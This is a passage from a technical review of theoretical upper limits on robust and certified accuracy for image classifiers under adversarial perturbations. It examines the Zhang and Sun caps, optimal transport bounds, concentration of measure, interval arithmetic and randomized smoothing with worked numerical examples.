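| Distribution of the two classes | Best clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
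| N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Uniform on [−2, −1] and on [1, 2] | 100% | 100% |

Probability theory therefore sets no limit below 100% that holds for every classification task. The limit depends on how much the classes overlap and, if there is an attacker, on how far apart the classes are compared with the attacker's budget.

Zhang and Sun give a further reason to doubt that a classifier can be robust everywhere. They argue that if every input had to have the same label as all its neighbours, every input would have the same label, because small steps from neighbour to neighbour can reach the whole input space. This is correct if inputs occur at every step. In the uniform example there are none between −1 and 1, so the label can change in that gap without affecting any real input.

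### Blurring the data over the budget

To derive an upper limit on robust accuracy, Zhang and Sun first blur the data by moving each input to a random point within its budget and keeping its label. With a budget of 0.5, an input at 0.3 labelled "dog" moves to a random point between −0.2 and 0.8 and is still labelled "dog". This convolves the data distribution with a uniform distribution over the budget.

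Blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. Suppose that it mixes two equally common inputs completely. One is a cat with probability 0.9 and the other is a cat with probability 0.2:

| | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Second input | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| After mixing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% |

Before mixing, a classifier can choose the better label for each input and average 85% accuracy, but afterwards it has to choose one label for both inputs. Zhang and Sun's proof uses the general form of this fact, which is that the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima. The result can also be proved without algebra. The original inputs can be blurred before they are classified, so any classifier for blurred data is also a randomised classifier for the original data, and no randomised classifier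 can have an error below the Bayes error.

In their tests at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons. On Chan, another artificial two-class dataset, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. Chan's density changes more sharply from place to place, and in its central region blurring even changed which class was more common.

The Bayes error of the blurred data gives a valid cap on robust accuracy:

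robust accuracy ≤ accuracy on blurred data ≤ 1 − Bayes error of blurred data

The left inequality holds because a classifier that is right everywhere within the budget is also right at a random point there. An input on which the classifier is not robust may still contribute to accuracy on blurred data, though it doesn't count towards robust accuracy. The caps are therefore 90.76% for Moons and 90.34% for Chan.

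These caps can be far above the true maximum. In the example with bell curves, the best accuracy on blurred data is 83.2%, while the true maximum is 69.1%, because a random change lowers accuracy much less than the worst possible change.

Zhang and Sun also claim that training for robustness amounts to fitting the blurred data, but the classifier that does best on blurred data may not be the most robust. Suppose that 40% of inputs are cats at 0, 30% are dogs at −1.5 and 30% are dogs at 1.5, with a budget of 1. After blurring, cats are spread from −1 to 1 and outnumber dogs everywhere in that range. The best classifier for the blurred data answers "cat" there, so it is robust for all of the cats but none of the dogs. Its robust accuracy is therefore 40%, compared with 60% for a classifier that always answers "dog".

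### A definition that requires every possible label

Zhang and Sun then present two kinds of cap, each based on a different definition of robustness. The stricter definition requires the classifier to be correct for every label that can occur at any point within the budget. If a point can be either a cat or a dog, no single answer can match both labels, so no classifier is robust at or near that point.

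In the bell-curve example, every point on the line can belong to either class, and the strict measure counts a rare label as much as a common one. Every classifier therefore has a strict robust accuracy of zero, even at a budget of zero, where clean accuracy can be 84.1%. Zhang and Sun prove that for K classes the strict error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, so it is at least twice the Bayes error for two classes.

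To measure strict accuracy, Zhang and Sun sampled many points near each test input and checked whether the network labelled all of them correctly. The result depends on the number of samples. If the most likely label at a nearby point has a probability of 0.99 and that point occurs 1,000 times in the sample, the chance of matching all 1,000 labels is about 0.004%. On Moons, a network with a certified accuracy of 84.24% had a strict accuracy of practically zero. Strict accuracy was 41.66% on FashionMNIST, compared with a certified accuracy of 73.78%, and 54.26% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.12%. Zhang and Sun suggest that such large drops may be a reason to rethink the requirement.

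The strict definition does not limit certified accuracy as researchers ordinarily measure it, because they compare every prediction within the budget with the original image's label. Zhang and Sun use another formula for this ordinary definition, which produces their best-known result.

### The 67.49% cap for CIFAR-10

According to Zhang and Sun, no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They compare this cap with published records of 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023. If the cap were right, certified training at this budget would be close to its limit, since AD-CERT, the best of the deterministic methods compared earlier, reaches 65.08%.

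The formula starts with the classifier that does best on the blurred data. The cap is the share of blurred inputs that meet two conditions:

- This classifier labels the input correctly.
- No blurred input within the budget ε of it receives a different label.

The bell curves provide a test, because the true maximum is known. The check that follows is this reference's own calculation. At a budget of 0.5, the best classifier for the blurred data has its boundary at 0, so a blurred dog meets both conditions if it lies above 0.5. A dog that blurring has moved by u lies there with probability Φ(0.5 + u). Averaging over all u from −0.5 to 0.5 gives

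cap = ∫₀¹ Φ(z) dz = Φ(1) + φ(1) − φ(0) = 0.8413 + 0.2420 − 0.3989 = 0.6844

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. By symmetry, the figure for cats is the same. The formula thus gives a cap of 68.4%, but a boundary at 0 has a robust accuracy of 69.1%. A cap that an actual classifier exceeds is not a valid cap.

The formula fails here because it applies the budget twice. It moves each input by up to 0.5 and then requires the moved input to withstand a further 0.5. Some inputs move away from the boundary and become safe, but more move towards it and become unsafe. Without the blurring, the same two conditions give the true maximum, 69.1%.

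The same fault can appear when classes do not overlap. In the uniform example, a boundary at 0 still has 100% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.8. But blurring by 0.8 moves some dogs down to 0.2 and some cats up to −0.2. Five per cent of the blurred inputs then lie within 0.8 of the other class, so the formula gives a cap of 95%.

The formula also measures only one classifier, but a cap has to hold for all classifiers. With cats at 0 and dogs at −1.5 and 1.5, the best classifier for the blurred data changes its label at −1 and 1. Only the blurred dogs below −2 or above 2 are far enough from a change of label, so the formula gives a cap of 15%, but a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust accuracy of 60%.

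None of this proves that a classifier can exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10. It shows only that the formula doesn't rule it out.

### Estimated densities

Even a valid formula would need the distribution of the images, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a small hill of probability on every sample image and adds up the hills for each class. The width of the hills affects how much the classes seem to overlap.

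In the uniform example, with unlimited samples and bell-shaped hills of standard deviation 1, the estimated Bayes error is about 7.5%, although the true value is zero. The estimate falls to about 0.0002% when the standard deviation is 0.25. A large sample allows narrow hills on a line, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Even tens of thousands of images leave almost all of that space empty, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about what lies between them.

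### Published results against the cap

Five years before the 67.49% cap appeared, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) reported a higher certified accuracy in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their classifier reached 68.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. They used randomized smoothing with an ℓ2 radius of about 0.435, which covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. Zhang and Sun's list of records appears to leave out smoothing, perhaps because smoothing certificates hold only with a stated confidence. This makes little difference here, because false certificates add at most about 0.1 points to the score on average.

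Sampling error matters more. Salman and colleagues ran certification on all 10,000 test images, which gives a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, but their score is only 0.7 points above the cap. They also reported whichever of their networks did best at this radius, which favours a network that scored well by chance. The expected certified accuracy of their network could therefore be slightly below the 67.49% cap, so the result does not refute the cap on its own.

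A cap on accuracy for CIFAR-10 images has to hold however the classifier learned to label them, even if it was trained on extra data, as some of Salman and colleagues' networks were. Zhang and Sun might also object to the extra data, because they require any additional data to count as part of the distribution when calculating the Bayes error.

Accuracy under attack is stronger evidence against the cap. The leading network on RobustBench in April 2026 kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. If its robust accuracy at 2/255 were below 67.49%, more than 6% of the test images would need to have an adversarial example within 2/255 that AutoAttack missed while searching a radius four times as large, which is possible but unlikely. The true limit on robust accuracy at 2/255 is therefore probably well above 67.49%, even if no current method can certify that much.

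### Robustness to most changes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, ask how much higher the limit would be if a classifier had to withstand most, rather than all, of the changes within the budget. They count an input as robust if the classifier labels it correctly and at most a share κ of the changes alters the label. They mostly use κ = 0.1.

In the bell-curve example, with a budget of 0.5 and a boundary at 0, a dog at 0.4 now counts as robust because only the lowest tenth of its range, −0.1 to 0.9, is on the wrong side. The score rises from 69.1% to Φ(0.6) = 72.6%, still well below the clean accuracy of 84.1%.

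The gain can be much larger in many dimensions. Zhang and Sun show that, for the classifier with the best score, an input that withstands most ℓ∞ changes of size ε withstands all changes up to

ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

where n is the number of dimensions. In one dimension with κ = 0.1, this is 0.8ε, or 0.4 in the example. For a CIFAR-10 image it is only about ε/1,900. Withstanding 90% of the changes within 2/255 therefore guarantees almost nothing against the worst one, and the limit on this kind of accuracy can be close to the limit on clean accuracy.

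Zhang and Sun's experiments fit this pattern. A network trained for robustness to most changes scored 90.63% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They also tested voting, in which the classifier returns the most common label among 100 random changes of the input, much as randomized smoothing does. Voting improved the score in all 12 combinations of dataset and training method, by 0.1 to 5.3 points. On CIFAR-10 it raised the best network's score to 90.77%.

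They prove that the highest possible score never falls as κ rises and always lies between the limits for full robustness and clean accuracy. This follows from the definitions, since a larger κ only relaxes the requirement. They also present the formula behind the 67.49% figure as the exact minimum error, which makes their numerical caps less reliable. For the bell curves at κ = 0.1, the cap is 72.1%, again below the 72.6% that a boundary at 0 achieves.

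A tolerance of 10% may be acceptable when changes come from random noise, but an attacker can choose which change to use. If a tenth of the permitted changes alter the label, an attacker who tries ten at random has a 65% chance of finding one that works.

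## How much error real data and certification methods force

Class overlap can force some error, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much it forces on photographs. Certified accuracy can also fall short of 100% because training did not find the best classifier, or because the certification method could not prove that a robust prediction is robust. The shortfall splits exactly into these parts:

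100% − certified accuracy = (100% − R*) + (R* − R) + (R − certified accuracy)

Here R is the classifier's robust accuracy and R* is the highest robust accuracy any classifier could have. The bracketed terms are, in order, the error due to the data, to learning and to the proof.

The small CIFAR-10 network has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so the proof accounts for at most 0.4 points of its 68-point shortfall from 100%. The rest is counted as learning error, even though some of it may come from the certification method, because training a network to be easy to certify usually lowers its robust accuracy.

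### Distances between differently labelled images

If two images are at most 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can move both to the point halfway between them. When their labels differ, no classifier can be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the closest images with different labels, using the ℓ∞ distance:

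| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Budget at which two training images first conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column gives half the distance between the closest training images. On CIFAR-10 it is about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. By comparison, Zhang and Sun's 67.49% cap would mean a forced error of over 30% at only 2/255.

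The table leaves out a few faulty examples. One SVHN training image appears twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other. Three Restricted ImageNet images also appear twice, labelled as a cat in one copy and a dog in the other. These duplicates force errors even without an attacker, but on Restricted ImageNet they force only three errors in about 258,000 training images.

Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs of different classes are more than 2r apart, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy at a budget of r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker changes an image of a cat by at most r, the image is still within r of the cat class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. The distance to each class changes by at most the distance the input moves, so half the gap between the two smallest distances is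 a certified radius. For an unaltered input that gap is more than 2r, so certified accuracy at r can also be 100%. Computing these distances would, however, require a list of all possible inputs in each class, which nobody has.

To check that an ordinary network could do the same, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031. This suggests that neither the test images nor the network design forces much error at this budget, although the scores aren't certified and don't predict performance on new images.

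The distances are much weaker evidence about photographs in general. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement after giving the images random labels. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was then 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets. Both distances are still more than twice the budget, yet no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance. A sample can therefore be separated even if the classes overlap completely.

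This happens because a sample leaves a high-dimensional space almost empty. Suppose two classes in 3,072 dimensions follow the same distribution, with every coordinate drawn independently from N(0, 1). Two random inputs are then typically about √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 78 apart in ℓ2 distance, and even among 60,000 inputs, no two are close.

None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062, or twice the budget, of a differently labelled training image. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of new images from the same source lie that close to a differently labelled image among these 50,000 training images. This result does not show how many lie that close to differently labelled images that the source could produce but that are not in the training set.

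Some datasets are not separated even as samples. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports on 13 datasets outside the image benchmarks. Eight were fully separated, but the other five contained examples with nearly identical features and different labels, mostly where the features had been converted to binary values. In the worst of these five, separating the classes by even a tiny distance required removing 32% of the examples. A deterministic classifier must therefore fail on at least 32% of that dataset at a budget of 0.00001.

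### Pairing inputs that an attacker can confuse

When some inputs do conflict, counting the conflicts overstates the forced error, because giving up on one input can resolve several of them. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, give the exact minimum for two equally common classes. Take two cats and two dogs on a line, with these distances between them:

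| | Dog at 1.5 | Dog at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Cat at 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

With a budget of 1, an attacker can confuse two animals that are at most 2 apart. The dog at 1.5 conflicts with both cats, but each animal counts in only one pair, so there is at most one confusable pair. That pair forces one error among the four animals, so the minimum robust error is 25%. A classifier that labels everything below 4.5 "cat" achieves this by misclassifying only the dog at 1.5.

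At a budget of 1.5, the cat at 3 also conflicts with the dog at 6. Two separate conflicting pairs are now possible, so the minimum error rises to 50%. A classifier can reach this minimum by always answering "cat".

Optimal transport extends this pairing to whole distributions. It asks for the cheapest way to move the probability of one class onto the other. Here a move costs 0 if the two inputs are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

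minimum robust error = (1 − lowest average cost) / 2

In the example with a budget of 1, moving one cat to a dog has a cost of 0 and moving the other has a cost of 1, so the average cost is 0.5 and the minimum error is again 25%. For the bell curves N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) at a budget of 0.5, the formula gives a minimum error of 30.9%, which matches the maximum robust accuracy of 69.1% found earlier.

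Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 images of cats and 2,000 of horses from the CIFAR-10 training set. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the minimum error stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, or 51/255. They also trained a network against ℓ2 attacks. Its error on the same images was above the minimum, and training no longer converged beyond a budget of 1.5.

With more than two classes, random answers can raise the best possible robust accuracy, though not the best possible clean accuracy. Suppose images of a cat, a dog and a horse are equally common, each is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.9 from the other two, and an attacker can move an image by up to 1. The attacker can move any two of the images to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier can therefore be robust on only one image, which gives a robust accuracy of 33%. A classifier that picks at random between the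 two possible labels at each such point is right half the time on all three images under attack, which gives 50%.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for many classes that accounts for such triangles. On the CIFAR-10 training set, the method gives a minimum error of zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2, where the best certified networks on a leaderboard at the time had errors of 60% and 80%.

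Differences between training and test images could explain part of that gap, but Dai and colleagues also found large gaps on training images alone. With 1,000 images each of aeroplanes, birds and ships, an adversarially trained network had an error of about 60% at a budget where the minimum error was near zero. Larger networks helped only slightly, and only at the smaller budgets.

These minimum errors are exact for the sample but tend to be too low for the distribution. The best classifier for the distribution has, on average, the same error rate on a sample as on the distribution, but a classifier chosen to fit that sample can have a lower one. A minimum of zero on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that conflicts within the sample do not explain current scores, though a much larger collection might still contain conflicts.

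### Concentration of measure

Other researchers have derived forced errors from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Many such spaces have a property called concentration of measure, which means that almost every point lies close to any set with a substantial share of the probability.

Suppose that every coordinate of an input follows N(0, 1) independently, and that a classifier mislabels a share μ of inputs. The share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of a mislabelled one is then at least

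Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε)

The errors are hardest to reach when they all lie on one side of a flat boundary, the same worst case that determines the radius in randomized smoothing. Moving that boundary by ε adds ε inside the formula. Any other arrangement of the errors puts at least as many inputs within reach:

| Error rate without an attack | Forced error at ε = 0.5 | Forced error at ε = 1 | Forced error at ε = 2 |
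|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 13.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are robust errors if the change preserves the true label. The budgets are small compared with a typical input's distance from the centre, which is about 55 for 3,072 coordinates. However, the last row shows that the formula does not force any error on a classifier that makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs.

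Three well-known results use this kind of geometry, each with different assumptions:

| Result | Inputs | Classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | points on two spheres, one inside the other | those that make some errors |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any distribution that is concentrated enough | those that make some errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | classes spread through a cube, with limited density | all, including perfect ones |

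*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies a dataset of two concentric spheres, each with its own label. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) explains that, for a given error rate, the errors on a sphere are hardest to reach when they form a round cap. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point to a cap covering 1% of the surface is only about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% increases that distance to about 0.14. *Adversarial Spheres* concludes that only a lower test error can make a classifier much more robust on this dataset. A boundary halfway between the spheres makes no errors and withstands every change smaller than half the gap.

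*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument from spheres to a broad family of distributions, including the uniform distribution on a cube.

The theorem from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, needs no initial errors. It treats images as points in a cube where every colour value runs from 0 to 1, and assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. An input from that class is then either misclassified already or within ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

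1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with a density of 1 for inputs spread evenly over the whole cube. If three classes each fill a third of the cube evenly, U is 3. The forced error is then at least 56% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 98% at a budget of 1, even for a perfect classifier.

At a budget of 0.5, the formula gives a result above zero only if U is below about 7, which requires a class to occupy at least a seventh of all possible images. Every class of photographs occupies far less, because almost all possible images look like random noise.

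In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how little of the cube some real classes occupy, using pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box that just contained its images and wrote it as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values. For seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80. If the images of a class all lie in such a box, U is at least e^(0.80 × 3,072), which has more than a thousand digits.

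With that value, the formula does not imply any error until the budget reaches about 28. An attacker with a budget of 27.7 can already turn every image of this size into the same uniform grey, so the theorem, though correct, adds nothing beyond this obvious limit for these images.

The boxes are probably too small. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, but the seed dataset has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expanded each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, rotations, crops and other edits. At 96 × 96 pixels, an image has 27,648 values, only slightly fewer than the number of images, which may explain part of the rise in λ to 2.91 at this size. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even a far larger box would make the formula useless at ordinary budgets.

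Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This condition does not guarantee a robust classifier, because the classes must also be far enough apart, which nobody can practically check for real images.

In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks became easier at higher resolutions when the size of a change was averaged over the colour values. The mean squared change needed to fool an adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed images fell from 0.0001 at 128 × 128 pixels to 0.000043 at 400 × 400. But the larger image has almost ten times as many values, so the total ℓ2 change rose from about 2.2 to 4.6. Whether higher resolution makes a network more vulnerable therefore depends on how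 the size of a change is measured. They leave open whether the trend comes from the images or from the design of the networks.

### Why training may miss a robust classifier

A robust classifier can exist even if the training data contain too little information to find it. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest error that any learning method can achieve when the classes follow N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), meaning that every coordinate varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. The learner does not know μ and has to estimate it from examples. Take 3,072 dimensions, entries of μ with a typical size of 0.13, and an attacker who can change every value by 0.05. Their formula then gives approximately:

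| Training examples | Lowest clean error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 0.003% |

Ten training examples are enough for nearly perfect clean accuracy but leave a robust error of 12%. Clean classification can combine thousands of weak features, but an attacker can cancel any feature whose signal is smaller than 0.05. A robust classifier must therefore rely on the stronger features, and only with more data can it distinguish the real ones from noise.

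The same problem occurs when the classes do not overlap. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) examines classes that a linear boundary separates with a margin. With the same training data, the expected robust error can exceed the expected clean error by a factor proportional to the number of dimensions.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, a network adversarially trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but 43.5% on the test images. TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the network's output, reached 48.6% on the test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised this to 52.3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 43 points to 26. Both runs used the same images, so at least the error that dropout removed came from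 the training method.

Pixel distances between images also give a learner little help. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that classes can be separated even when an image is closer to one from another class than to any from its own. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 away on average, compared with 0.476 when labels are random. These distances therefore give little information to a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. Yang and colleagues also cite a constructed problem in which a robust classifier exists but takes far more computation to find than an accurate one.

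### What interval arithmetic can certify

Interval bound propagation can fail to certify a robust network, but another network that computes the same function may be easy to certify. The earlier example used the margin

m = relu(s) − relu(s − 0.5), with s = x₁ + x₂

at the point (1, 0). Intervals certified it only for budgets below 0.125, although the true radius is 0.5. The same margin can be written with one relu inside another:

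m = 0.5 − relu(0.5 − relu(s))

With a budget of 0.2, s lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so 0.5 − relu(s) lies between −0.9 and −0.1. The outer relu maps this whole range to zero, so the margin is exactly 0.5. At a budget of 0.3, the intervals give a margin between 0.4 and 0.5, which is also exact. Because s appears only once in the new formula, the method no longer treats one quantity as two independent ones, so it can certify every budget below 0.5.

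Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds over every box of inputs are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum. If classes are more than 2r apart, the difference between the distances to the classes is a continuous function that separates them, so some network approximates it closely enough for interval bounds to certify every input at radius r. The theorem does not guarantee that this network is small or that training can find it.

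Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, showed that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid requirement on those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which fixes the function and the tolerance first and then chooses a network to suit them. Here the network is fixed first, and the requirement that cannot be proved may demand more precision than the network's tolerance allows.

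Their second result concerns networks with a single hidden layer. For any radius below 1, they construct a finite set of points that are 2 apart. A robust classifier therefore exists, but interval analysis cannot certify any single-hidden-layer network on this set at that radius. The rewritten margin above shows how a second layer can help. Neither result gives a maximum certified accuracy for deep networks on CIFAR-10, and neither applies to complete verifiers.

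### Randomized smoothing in high dimensions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that the ℓ2 radius certified by smoothing is similar for small and large images, so the ℓ∞ change it covers shrinks as the number of colour values grows. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 but about 12.2 on full-size ImageNet.

With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so a radius of 12.2 needs noise with σ of at least 3.2. Colour values run only from 0 to 1, so such noise hides almost everything in the picture. Several research groups have proved that this barrier applies to smoothing certificates in general when they use only the vote share, and other kinds of noise do not remove it.

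The classifier may be robust beyond this barrier, because the vote share does not show whether the errors occur close to the image or only far away. Li and colleagues therefore draw a second set of noisy copies from a different distribution, such as one that stays closer to the image. If the classifier labels nearly all of these correctly, a nearby boundary is no longer plausible and the certified radius can grow.

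They prove that the radius can reach at least

0.02 × σ × √d

for large enough d. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for images of any size, or about 2.6/255 when σ = 0.5. The proof requires a special noise distribution with more weight near the image, and a base classifier that makes no errors at all within a certain distance, apart from a set of probability zero. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet this condition for a significant share of images.

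No finite sample can confirm that there are no errors, so Li and colleagues allow for sampling error in their certificates. Their certified radii were still larger than the standard ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The radii kept growing as they increased the number of copies from 200,000 to 800,000, so part of the remaining shortfall comes from limited computing time.
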